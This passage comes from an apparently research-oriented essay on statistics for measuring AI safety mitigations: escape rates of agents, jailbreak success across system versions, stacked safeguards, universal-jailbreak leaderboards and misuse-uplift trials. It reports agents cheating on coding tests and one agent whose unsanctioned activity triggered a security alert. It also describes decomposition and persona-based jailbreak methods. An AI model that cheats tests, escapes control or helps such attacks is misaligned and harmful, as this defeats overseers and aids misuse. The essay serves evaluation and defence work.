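| More safe stops | 5% | 10% | 10% | 18.9% | 30% | 40% |
| Slower work | 5% | 5% | 0% | 32.6% | −22% | −50% |

The first change is leaky protection, but its efficacy doesn't fall to zero as the number of steps grows, because many runs finish before the agent escapes. The second works much like deterrence, because the agent takes fewer steps but is as likely to escape at each one as before. A rate per step would therefore show no benefit. In the last row, a safeguard slows the permitted work and gives the agent more opportunities to escape.

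Some evidence suggests that safe stops can have a large effect. ImpossibleBench, which Bouke cites, contains coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks, but on 9% when it could hand a task to a person, an efficacy of 83%. Bouke points out that these totals don't show whether the agent stopped before it would have cheated or the new option made it less inclined to cheat in the first place.

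Standard survival curves give the wrong answer here if the analyst treats completed runs as if observation had stopped before they ended. For the agent in the first row, the Kaplan-Meier method would then estimate that 40% of runs end in an escape within ten steps, instead of 26.8%. The 40% would be correct only for an agent that never finished its work.

Runs that the tester cuts short do need such a correction, which statisticians call an adjustment for censoring. Suppose that within the first ten steps of 100 runs, 10 runs end in an escape and 40 in completion. The tester ends 30 of the remaining 50 to save money and continues the other 20, four of which escape in the next ten steps. Dividing the 14 escapes by 100 runs gives 14%, but this treats the 30 unfinished runs as safe. A better estimate applies the 20% escape rate of the continued runs to all 50, which gives 10 later escapes and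 a total of 20%. Bouke recommends the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which makes this correction at every step while keeping the different endings separate.

The correction assumes that the unfinished runs would have gone like the others. This assumption is reasonable if the tester fixed the limit in advance, but doubtful if the agent's behaviour caused the stop. For example, an agent's unsanctioned activity set off a security alert on 28 July, and AISI ended all its runs within an hour. Any runs still in progress could have added to the 19 actions. A mitigation that automatically stops suspicious runs creates the same problem, so the tester should record those stops as a separate outcome. Of the 102 evaluations that Bouke reviewed, 79 did not even clearly distinguish running out of steps from failing the task.

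## Attackers who adapt and safeguards that are patched or stacked

The calculations so far assume that the system and the attacks stay the same throughout a test, but over several months both usually change. Suppose tests put a mitigation's efficacy at 80% in January but only 40% in July. The July testers may have made more attempts per request, which lowers the cumulative efficacy of a leaky mitigation. Attackers may have learned better methods and shared them. The developer may have updated the system. Or the testers may have changed the requests, the judge or the settings.

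### Rerunning old attacks on the new system

A tester can separate these causes by keeping copies of January's system and attacks. In July, the tester runs both the old and new attacks against both the old and new systems, with the same number of attempts per request.

| Success rate per attempt | January system | July system |
|---|---|---|
| January attacks | 1% | 0.5% |
| July attacks | 6% | 3% |

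The full table shows that the developer's updates halved the success rate, while better attacks raised it sixfold. The original January result and the latest July result alone would show only the net effect, a tripling from 1% to 3%.

Running January's attacks on January's system again checks the test itself. If the rate is now 2% instead of 1%, and chance can't explain the difference, something about the test has changed.

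| Cause of the change | Data that reveal it |
|---|---|
| More attempts | Results for each number of attempts, all from one test of an unchanged system |
| Better attacks | New attacks succeed more often than old ones on the old system |
| Updates by the developer | The same attacks succeed more or less often on the new system |
| A changed test | Old attacks on the old system no longer give the old result |

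To calculate the efficacy in July, the tester also has to run July's attacks on the July system without the mitigation. If 15% of them succeed, the efficacy is still 80%, and the attacks have become better whether or not the mitigation is in place. If only 5% succeed, the efficacy has fallen to 40%, because attackers have learned to get around this mitigation in particular.

Old attacks can make a new system look safer than it is. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) adapted published attacks instead of copying them, because they expect providers to patch the exact versions that circulate widely. If the developer in the example above had patched only those exact versions, the success rate would fall to almost zero for January's attacks and stay at 6% for July's. Testers should therefore also write new versions of the old attacks.

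Small changes in the test can greatly change an attack's success rate. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, sent the same attack prompts to seven open models and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. They tested each model with and without an instruction to adopt one of five personalities. One attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded 2% of the time by default and 58% with one of the personalities. The success rate of another attack, on Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 54% by default to 2% with a personality. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate above the default.

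Park and colleagues switched off the randomness in the models' answers, so sampling cannot explain these differences. A developer who made a chatbot's tone friendlier between two tests could easily mistake the tone's effect for the effect of a safety update. If the product also has the new tone, the change in risk is real, but the mitigation didn't cause it.

### Testing a fix on the failures that prompted it

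Developers often test a fix on the requests that got through before, which can make a useless fix look effective. Suppose 1,000 requests each succeed 5% of the time. One round of testing finds about 50 successes, and the developer then makes a fix that does nothing. When those 50 requests are retried, each still has a 5% chance of success, so only two or three succeed, and the fix has an apparent efficacy of about 95%. In about 8% of such tests, none of the 50 succeed again, and the apparent efficacy is 100%.

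This is an example of regression to the mean. The 50 requests were no easier than the other 950, and their success in the first round was luck. If requests differ in difficulty, the first round picks out more of the easy ones, and more of them succeed again. Since two attempts at the same request both succeed with probability p², a fix that does nothing gives:

apparent efficacy = 1 − (average of p² ÷ average of p)

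| Requests with an average chance of 5% | Succeed again on the retest | Apparent efficacy of a useless fix |
|---|---|---|
| All equally easy | 5% | 95% |
| Beta distribution, α = 1, β = 19 | 9.5% | 90% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.2, β = 3.8 | 24% | 76% |
| One in 20 always succeeds, the others never | 100% | 0% |

Real attacks can produce a large bias. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested two families of attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, without safeguards. They ran each family three times on 100 harmful requests. The first family succeeded on 74% of requests, and the correlation between the results of two runs averaged 0.62. The second family succeeded on 22%, and the correlation averaged 0.30.

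If two runs have the same success rate p and a correlation φ, a request that succeeded in one run succeeds in the other with probability p + φ(1 − p). This probability is 90% for the first family and 45% for the second. A useless fix tested only on requests that had succeeded before would therefore appear to have an efficacy of 10% against the first family and 55% against the second.

The judge's errors add to the bias. With a false positive rate of 1%, about 60 of the 1,000 requests would seem to succeed in the first round, but nine or ten of those would be false positives. Nearly all of the false positives would disappear on the retest, even if the fix did nothing.

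One remedy is a control retest, in which the tester also retries the 50 requests on the system without the fix. If a leaky fix lowers the chance of success from 5% to 1%, the tester can expect 2.5 successes without the fix and 0.5 with it. Comparing these two numbers gives the correct efficacy of 80%, whereas comparing 0.5 with the original 50 successes would give 99%. A single retest yields too few successes to be reliable, but 100 attempts per request would raise the expected numbers to 250 and 50.

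A control retest can't show whether the fix works on other requests. Suppose the fix blocks only those 50 requests. The control retest would give an efficacy of 100%, although attackers with other requests would notice no difference. So the tester also needs to test both versions of the system on requests that the developer has not seen. With 1,000 of them, about 50 would succeed on each version, and the efficacy would be zero.

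The tester must choose the fresh requests without regard to whether they succeeded on the old system, since selecting for success would bring the bias back. If fresh requests are scarce, the tester can withhold from the developer half of the requests that originally succeeded and retest those on both versions. The retest shows whether the fix extends to similar requests, but not how well it works on requests in general.

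### When safeguards fail together

Developers also respond to new attacks by adding safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same inputs. Consider only the attacks that would succeed on the unprotected system. If one safeguard lets through a share p₁ of them and another lets through p₂, the share that gets past both is:

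p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the two safeguards' failures. If each safeguard has an efficacy of 80%, each lets through 20% of these attacks. With independent failures (ρ = 0), 4% get past both, so the combined efficacy is 96%. With ρ = 0.5, 12% get past both, and the combined efficacy is 88%. With ρ = 1, the second safeguard adds nothing, and the combined efficacy stays at 80%.

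Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that testers can measure joint failure in three ways, which answer different questions.

| Estimand | How to measure it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability of requests | Attack each safeguard separately, with prompts written for it | Can attackers get the same requests past both? |
| Joint failure on a prompt | Send identical prompts through both | Does one safeguard catch what the other misses? |
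| Success against the whole stack | Attack all the safeguards together | What can an attacker achieve against the real system? |

The formula applies when both safeguards are given the same prompt. An attacker may get the same request past each of two safeguards using different prompts, where each safeguard would have caught the prompt that got past the other. Knowing which requests get past each safeguard separately therefore isn't enough to calculate ρ.

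The study tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, including filters on the prompt, two classifiers that read the model's activations, and a guard model that classified both prompts and answers. When the researchers attacked each safeguard separately, the correlations between pairs that excluded the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations are little evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses, because two runs of the same attack with no safeguard already had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair exceeded that average by more than 0.03, well within the uncertainty.

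Most of the correlation came from some requests being harder than others. Controlling for how often each request succeeded on the unprotected model removed 71% of the average correlation between these pairs. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that two safeguards work in similar ways, though the safeguards still aren't independent.

Testing safeguards on identical prompts can be just as misleading. Two of the safeguards had a correlation of 1 on 800 shared prompts because neither blocked any of them. Testers should also send the prompts to the unprotected model, which would have shown here that the safeguards had no effect.

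### Attacking the whole stack

Testers who have only separate results for each safeguard might predict how often attacks will succeed against a stack by counting the requests that got past every safeguard in those separate tests. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, the prediction was 47%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked all six together, 57% of requests succeeded. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so stacking them lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points, less than half the predicted 18.

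The researchers attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance could also explain it. An attack that succeeds in one run may fail in the next, so fewer requests succeed in both of two runs than in either run alone. With no safeguard, the formula above gives a success rate of 67% for both runs, compared with 74% for one. This seven-point difference is about as large as the gaps of seven to nine points for the four pairs of safeguards that the researchers also attacked together.

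The effect of luck grows with the number of runs. If the chances of success follow a Beta distribution with the same average and correlation, only about 56% of requests would succeed in all six unprotected runs. The prediction from separate tests is too optimistic either way, so a developer still has to test attacks against the whole stack.

The evidence that safeguards interact is stronger on harmless prompts, because nobody had to search for an attack that worked. The unprotected model refused 8 of 100 such prompts. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the prompts were refused at least once. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had stopped by itself. Part of a stack's apparent efficacy may therefore come from refusing nearly everything.

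### One guard model, two attack families

The guard model was by far the strongest of the seven safeguards. It lowered the success rate of the first family of attacks from 74% to 3%, an efficacy of 96%. The second family got past it in 19% of attempts, although those attacks used only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts.

The second family of attacks succeeded in 67 of 300 attempts on the unprotected model and 58 of 300 with the guard model. That is an efficacy of 13%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that the guard model is still useful because 81% of these attempts failed against it, but 78% failed without it. The comparison may understate the guard model's efficacy. In the main experiment, attacks on each safeguard had a head start because they began with prompts that already worked on the unprotected model, and the second family may have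 had the same advantage.

A developer who tested with the first family in January and the second in July would see efficacy fall from 96% to 13% without any change in the guard model. Running both families on both dates would show that the switch in families caused the drop. Neither figure alone describes the guard model's efficacy, because attackers can choose whichever family works better.

The share of attacks that a safeguard blocks can instead overstate its benefit. On Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily than Vicuna, one of the classifiers blocked the attacks on 48 of 100 requests, but only one of those 48 had succeeded without the classifier.

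### How long an expert needs

Some testers measure how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many harmful requests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two models released six months apart. Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute needed about ten minutes to find one in the earlier model and over seven hours in the later one. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the difference as 40-fold and adds that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

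Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric". The ten minutes measure how long the team took to apply a public attack it already knew, while the seven hours include the time spent searching for an attack. A developer could remove much of the difference by patching that one public attack.

Each figure may also come from a single search. If the chance of finding a jailbreak is constant from hour to hour, one search that takes seven hours is compatible with an average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. The ratio of two such times is even less certain. An observed 40-fold difference could reflect a true ratio anywhere from 1 to about 1,600, at 95% confidence. Several independent searches per model would narrow this range considerably.

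Davies says that his team of testers has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. If the testers had become faster by the time they reached the later model, the 40-fold difference would understate how much its safeguards had improved. They could check by trying their latest methods on the earlier model, as in the comparison of January's and July's attacks.

The time an expert needs also depends heavily on the type of harmful request. For one model, Davies reports about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different providers, the time ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. He attributes the improvements mainly to investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers, rather than to the models becoming more capable.

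The time experts need to find a jailbreak doesn't directly measure a mitigation's efficacy, because attackers can share what they find. If 1,000 people use a jailbreak that took seven hours to discover, the search time averages about 25 seconds per person. Until the developer fixes the jailbreak, the mitigation may offer almost no protection against those people. The time it takes to detect and fix a shared jailbreak therefore matters as much as the time it takes to find one.

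### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues counted universal jailbreaks in July 2026 for the leaderboard mentioned earlier. They built attacks by combining known techniques, trying 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical or cyber threats.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
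|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Expert guidance raised the share of universal jailbreaks from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both tests used the same models, so the difference came from the attacks. The experts mostly made better use of weaknesses that the random search had also found. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five areas, the success rates of random and expert-guided attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93.

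Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attempts is good evidence that they are rare, but some could still exist. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to 0.3% of combinations could be universal jailbreaks. The researchers count more than 100 million combinations, so if the 1,000 were a simple random sample, this limit would allow at least 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore warns that the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's tools, not market prices.

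The 75% threshold can also exaggerate the effect of a fix. If every attack succeeded on 80% of requests before the fix and 70% after it, the number of universal jailbreaks would fall to zero, but the success rate would fall by only 12.5% (the fix's efficacy).

The researchers ran the same test on Grok 4.3, an earlier version of Grok 4.5. The number of expert-guided attacks that were universal for biological threats fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to zero on Grok 4.5, but the numbers in the other four areas were similar or higher. The random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for the newer model. Because the attacks were the same, better attackers cannot explain either change, but the two versions may differ in much more than their safeguards.

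### Why two MLCommons results are not a trend

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measures how much more often models give unsafe answers when a request comes with a jailbreak, and calls the difference the resilience gap. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports an average gap of 19.8 percentage points for version 0.5 of the test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of unsafe answers rises from 11.08% without a jailbreak to 18.65% with one, a gap of 7.57 points.

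Maple and colleagues warn against concluding from this that models have become much harder to jailbreak. The two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges. Version 0.5 covered 39 text models, and MLCommons measured their behaviour without jailbreaks on 1,200 public prompts. Version 1.0 covered eight models and 264 requests. The researchers selected these requests partly by how other models answered them, keeping those that most models handled safely but at least two did not.

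The choice of models alone could explain most of the difference. In version 1.0, the three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier result. If the overall figure is a simple average, the five larger models must have averaged about −0.5 points. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers with a jailbreak than without one. They may have detected the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or the judge may have misjudged their answers.

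The judge is a serious source of uncertainty. On a set of answers labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of answers in the main test, even if every answer had been safe. It flagged far fewer, so the error rates can't apply to the main test or be used to correct its results. One likely reason for the difference is that the labelled set contained only answers to jailbreaks, which are harder to judge than plain refusals.

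Even with identical tests, a smaller gap between the rates of unsafe answers to jailbreaks and to plain requests would not necessarily mean less harm. A model that answered every harmful request would have a gap of zero. Refusal training can also make a model safer on both kinds of request while widening the gap. If it lowered the share of unsafe answers from 20% to 5% for plain requests and from 25% to 20% for jailbreaks, the gap would grow from 5 points to 15.

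To find out whether models have improved, MLCommons could run the version 1.0 test on some of the models from version 0.5. Comparing each model's results on the two versions would show the effect of changing the test, and the version 1.0 results would allow a direct comparison of old and new models.

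## From blocked answers to prevented harm

A harmful answer does damage only if someone can use it. Making a weapon, for instance, would take many correct answers and a lot of practical work, and some of the people an AI system refuses will find help elsewhere. Estimating harm from a success rate for answers therefore requires further assumptions, which can affect the estimate more than the success rate does.

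### A process with 50 steps

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe filters that check Claude's prompts and answers for information about weapons of mass destruction. They offered outside testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to ten dangerous questions. No tester got more than six answers as detailed as an unguarded model's.

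An appendix turns this result into an estimate of harm. It imagines a process of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. A step succeeds 95% of the time if the attacker has a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time if the answer has half the detail. Without the filters, every answer is fully detailed. With them, the attacker has a 60% chance of full detail at each step and otherwise gets half. The average chance of success per step with the filters is then:

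0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

If the steps are independent, the attacker's chance of completing the process is 7.7% (0.95^50) without the filters and 0.0002% (0.77^50) with them, so the filters make success about 36,000 times less likely.

Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold, but averages and medians differ widely in this model. An attacker who gets full detail on exactly 30 of the 50 steps, the typical number, is 376,000 times less likely to succeed than without the filters. The average reduction is smaller, at 36,000-fold, because a few lucky attackers get full detail on many more steps and account for most of the successes. The average is more relevant because expected harm depends on it. It is also very sensitive to the inputs. With a chance of 75% per step instead of 77%, it would be 136,000-fold.

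The researchers call the model "an illustrative tool" and list independence among its simplifications. They consider the 60% conservative because it comes from the best of more than 100 testers, who also got feedback on their answers. But the error from assuming independence can easily be larger than any safety margin from cautious inputs.

### One jailbreak for every step

Suppose that 60% of attackers have a jailbreak that works on every step, and the other 40% get half the detail throughout. The first group completes the process 7.7% of the time, the same as without the filters, and the second group almost never does. The overall chance of completion is 4.6%, only 1.7 times lower than without the filters, so the filters' efficacy is 40%, compared with 99.997% when the steps are independent. If the practical work also succeeds or fails as a whole, the process behaves like a single step.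 The chance of success then falls from 95% to 77%, which is a 1.23-fold reduction and an efficacy of 19%.

Attackers may also retry a failed step, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts could probably recover from some errors this way. Retrying helps if the filters are leaky, because each try brings a new answer with a 60% chance of full detail. It doesn't help if they are all-or-nothing, because the attacker always gets full detail on the same 30 steps and never on the other 20. A tester's six detailed answers out of ten are compatible with either kind of filter. The table assumes that the attacker notices every failure.

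| Tries per step | Process completed without filters | Reduction, leaky filters | Reduction, all-or-nothing filters | Reduction, one jailbreak for every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 36,000-fold | 376,000-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 2 | 88% | 13-fold | 300-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.8-fold | 14-fold | 1.7-fold |

If attackers get three tries at each step, leaky filters protect hardly better than filters that most attackers can switch off with one jailbreak. In practice a step may take weeks or use up scarce materials, and a mistake may go unnoticed until the end, so attackers may not get three tries. Evaluators should state how many tries per step they assume when they estimate harm.

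We can avoid assuming independence by estimating each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying these conditional chances always gives the correct chance that every step succeeds. When an attacker uses the same jailbreak for every step, the conditional chances are 77% for the first step, 83% for the second and 88% for the third, and they approach 95% at later steps because most attackers who get that far have a working jailbreak. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) define the phases of a cyberattack this way in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, though they acknowledge that their calculation neglects correlation between phases. Testers can measure the conditional chances by having each attacker work through a series of related requests, instead of pooling results from unrelated ones.

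### Efficacy against uplift

The 50-step model compares two versions of an AI system. It leaves out what people could achieve without one, which a developer needs to know to calculate uplift. Measuring a mitigation's effect on uplift takes three groups of people who attempt the same task: one without the model, one with the mitigated model and one with the unmitigated model. If their success rates are B, M and U, then:

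efficacy against uplift = 1 − (M − B) ÷ (U − B)

Suppose 5% succeed without the model, 7% with the mitigated model and 15% with the unmitigated one. The plain ratio gives an efficacy of 1 − 7 ÷ 15, or 53%. But the mitigation removes eight of the ten percentage points that the unmitigated model adds to the success rate, so its efficacy against uplift is 80%. The plain ratio is the better guide to how often the model's users will succeed, while the uplift ratio is the better guide to how much of the model's contribution the mitigation removes. Even a mitigation that removed all the uplift would have a plain efficacy of only 67%, because 5% would still succeed.

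The efficacy against uplift can exceed 100% if the mitigated model leaves people worse off than having no model. If only 4% of people succeeded with the mitigated model, the figure would be 110%. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) suggest in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that plausible but wrong answers often hinder misuse more than refusals do, because users recognise a refusal and look for another route. Their experiment did not assign people to one kind of answer or the other, so this remains a hypothesis.

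A mitigation also looks better than it is if the control group, which is not given the model, gets help from other AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such studies, warns that search engines increasingly include AI and that participants may use chatbots after hours. If such AI use raised the control group's success rate from 5% to 6%, the efficacy against uplift would appear to be 89% instead of 80%.

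*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends a different set of three groups: people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. Comparing them shows whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output. To measure a mitigation's effect, the tester also has to run the two groups that involve AI with and without the mitigation.

These designs need many participants. Even with 1,000 people in each group and the success rates above, the 95% confidence interval for efficacy against uplift would run from about 60% to 100%.

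### A laboratory trial with almost no uplift

The uplift ratio becomes unreliable when the unmitigated model provides little uplift, because its denominator is then close to zero. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides a realistic case. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

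Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The measured uplift is slightly negative, but the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They estimate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

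In a hypothetical third group, 77 people use a mitigated model and three of them succeed. The next table shows what the mitigation's efficacy against uplift would be if one or two more people had succeeded with the unmitigated models.

| Successes with unmitigated models | Uplift | Efficacy of the imaginary mitigation against uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 77 (measured) | −1.4 points | −94% |
| 5 of 77 | −0.1 points | about −3,000% |
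| 6 of 77 | +1.2 points | 321% |

None of these figures is meaningful. When the confidence interval for the uplift includes zero, a tester should report the three success rates and their differences without calculating a ratio.

Intermediate results can be more informative. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI models and 55.3% without them, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059). After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also fitted a model that combined all five tasks, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Researchers could test a mitigation on such tasks because far more people complete them, but they would have to assume that preventing progress on one task also prevents harm at the end.

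The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, but switching off a classifier does not remove refusal training from a model's weights, so the group with AI was only approximately unmitigated. Participants also made a virus that carries a fluorescent marker, a task that a safeguard might have no reason to block. A trial that tests refusals with harmless tasks like this could find no effect even if the same refusals would stop a request for a real weapon. The models date from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating the result as an upper limit for AI in general.

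### Studies with safeguards switched on

Zhang and colleagues gave novices access to several models with their safeguards in place. Accuracy on biology questions and computer tasks rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with the models. Of the participants with AI, 89.6% did not indicate any difficulty with the safeguards. The researchers conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use.

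The large uplift is good evidence that the safeguards left a lot of help available, but it doesn't measure their efficacy, because no group used the same models without them. Their efficacy against uplift is zero if accuracy without safeguards would have been 17%, and 80% if it would have been 65%. Participants who had no difficulty may also have asked questions that the safeguards were never meant to block.

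An Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing a mitigation. The researchers recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some participants used the model from the start, some never used it, and others planned without it and then revised their plans with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of a scoring scale for both new and revised plans. Only the uplift for radiological plans met this standard.

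Amazon then added adversarial examples to the model's training and updated its content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that the mitigated model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This result helps in deciding whether to release a model, but mitigations with very different efficacies could produce it. On a scale from 0 to 100, a drop in uplift from 11 points to 9 would be an efficacy of 18%, while a drop from 40 to 9 would be 78%, and both would end below the threshold. A model could also fall below the threshold in a smaller retest without any improvement, because the same uplift is less likely to be statistically significant when fewer people take part.

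*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) varies the safeguards directly but tests them on benchmark questions instead of people. It measures selectivity, the share of sensitive biology requests that a system restricts minus the share of matched harmless requests that it restricts. Two of six combinations of model and added filter passed the study's test, and both used the same Claude Opus model. The model provider's own refusals accounted for 55.3 percentage points of selectivity. Adding one filter lowered selectivity by 4.3 points, and adding the other left it unchanged. A tester who saw only the final results might have credited the filters with the whole effect. Mahato does not claim that any safeguard reduced biological risk.

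### Blocked users who go elsewhere

A trial can hold the alternatives fixed, but real users may switch to another service. If a mitigation has efficacy E and a share s of the users it blocks get equally good help elsewhere, the efficacy for total harm is:

E × (1 − s)

If a share s of blocked users successfully switch to an alternative, the mitigation's efficacy on the first attempt is multiplied by 1 − s. In the running example, efficacy falls from 80% to 40% if half of the blocked users switch successfully. If the alternative provides only a fraction h of the help, the factor becomes 1 − s × h. The developer can't measure s from its logs, because users who leave no longer appear in them, much like users whom a warning deters.

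The value of s also depends on what other developers do. Suppose two services are equally capable, and every blocked user tries the other one. If only one service has an all-or-nothing mitigation that stops 80% of requests, the mitigation prevents no harm. If both have one and they stop the same requests, together they prevent 80% of the harm. If they stop requests independently, they prevent only 64%, because a fifth of the requests that one service blocks get through on the other. Failing on the same requests reduces harm here because an attacker needs only one service to fail, whereas it increases harm when safeguards are stacked on one system and an attacker has to get past all of them.

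Developers recognise this dependence. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem" and note that OpenAI considers other companies' behaviour when it assesses risk. A developer could reasonably argue that its mitigation prevents little harm while a competitor offers the same help. But if every developer reasoned this way, none would add the mitigation, even though together they could prevent most of the harm.

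### Uplift over a weaker model

For many requests, an attacker's alternative is an open model that anyone can download and run without safeguards. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) uses such a model as its baseline. It defines uplift as the share of harmful tasks an attacker completes with a strong, guarded model, minus the share that a weak, unguarded model completes when asked directly.

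On this definition, uplift can't be large on easy tasks. Brown and colleagues found that, with a simple jailbreak, most of the models they tried scored above 80% on HarmBench's chemical, biological and cybercrime requests. If a weak model completes 80% of the tasks, a strong model can add at most 20 percentage points. Blocking such requests on the strong model prevents little harm, because s is close to one.

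The researchers therefore built a harder test. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing multiple-choice questions to be more dangerous. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, Claude Sonnet models refused to answer it, and weak models usually got it wrong. Of the 4,800 candidates, only 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions remained.

They then tested decomposition attacks, in which the weak model splits a harmful question into innocent-looking ones, puts these to the strong model and combines the answers. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly. The most effective decomposition attack answered 50.6% correctly. The weak model alone scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Asking GPT-5 directly therefore gave the attacker no uplift, while the decomposition attack added about 25 percentage points.

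If an unguarded GPT-5 could answer every question, its safeguards would have a plain efficacy of 99% against direct questions and 49% against decomposition. The efficacy against decomposition would be 66% if measured against uplift over the weak model. These estimates are rough because agreement between models is an imperfect substitute for verified answers, and because with only 50 questions, chance in their selection alone could shift the 50.6% by about 14 points either way.

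The baseline also rises as open models improve. In the earlier example, the three groups had success rates of 5%, 7% and 15%. If a new open model allows 12% to succeed, blocked users can switch to it, so the mitigation lowers the success rate from 15% to 12% instead of to 7%. Its efficacy is 100% because it removes all of the strong model's uplift over the open one, but it prevents only three percentage points of harm instead of eight. Developers should therefore report the difference in percentage points as well as the ratio.

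### From uplift to annual harm

Anterola and colleagues convert uplift into annual harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the severity, and subtract the result without AI from the result with AI. They add up these differences and multiply the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through a commercial interface, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for published weights.

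A mitigation's efficacy depends on which term it lowers. Suppose AI increases the number of cyberattacks by 20% and their chance of success by 25%. Together these raise harm by 50%, because 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5. A mitigation that undoes only the rise in the chance of success leaves harm 20% above its level without AI, an efficacy of 60% against the added harm. A mitigation that undoes only the rise in the number of attacks leaves harm 25% above that level, an efficacy of 50%. The two efficacies add up to more than 100% because the terms multiply, so a developer can't add them to get the mitigations' combined effect.

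Anterola and colleagues base the harm without AI on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their other inputs, including the release factors, as "author-calibrated priors for illustration". Suppose AI adds 10% to the cost of cybercrime, or $50 billion a year. A mitigation with an efficacy of 80% would prevent $40 billion of this added cost. But if the mitigation is leaky and every attacker makes 100 attempts, its efficacy in the running example is 36%, so it would prevent $18 billion. If half of the blocked attackers also find equal help elsewhere, it would prevent $9 billion.

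Estimates of the cost of cybercrime vary tenfold, even more than these figures do. The uncertainty about cost cancels out when a developer compares two mitigations for the same system, but the uncertainty about how each mitigation works remains.

For biological risk, Anterola and colleagues consider the evidence too thin to set a numerical threshold. The laboratory trial's results, for example, are compatible with effects of AI access ranging from cutting novices' success by three quarters to more than doubling it, so we can't tell whether those models provided any uplift for a mitigation to remove.
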